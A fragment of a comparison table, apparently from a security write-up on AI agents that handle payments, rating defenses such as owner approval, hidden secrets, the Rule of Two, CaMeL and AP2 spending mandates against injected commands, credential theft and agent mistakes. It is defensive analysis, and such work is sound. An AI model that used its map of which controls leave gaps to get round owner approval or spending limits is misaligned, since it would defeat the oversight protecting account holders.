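| Owner's approval outside the agent's control | Works if the owner reads the request and can spot the fraud | Works if the bank requires it for every payment | Works if the owner notices the mistake |
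| Secrets hidden from the model | Protects the secret, but not the account after login | Prevents theft from the model's context, but not of login cookies | Prevents the agent from revealing the secret by accident |
| Rule of Two | Reduces the most serious harm, if memory counts as untrustworthy input | Little effect | Little effect, except where it requires approval |
| CaMeL | Stops commands from changing the plan, and false data if the rules are strict | No effect | Little effect |
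| AP2 mandate with limits | Limits the payee, amount and time, but not the choice of product | Limits what a thief with the agent's key can spend | Limits the cost of a mistake |
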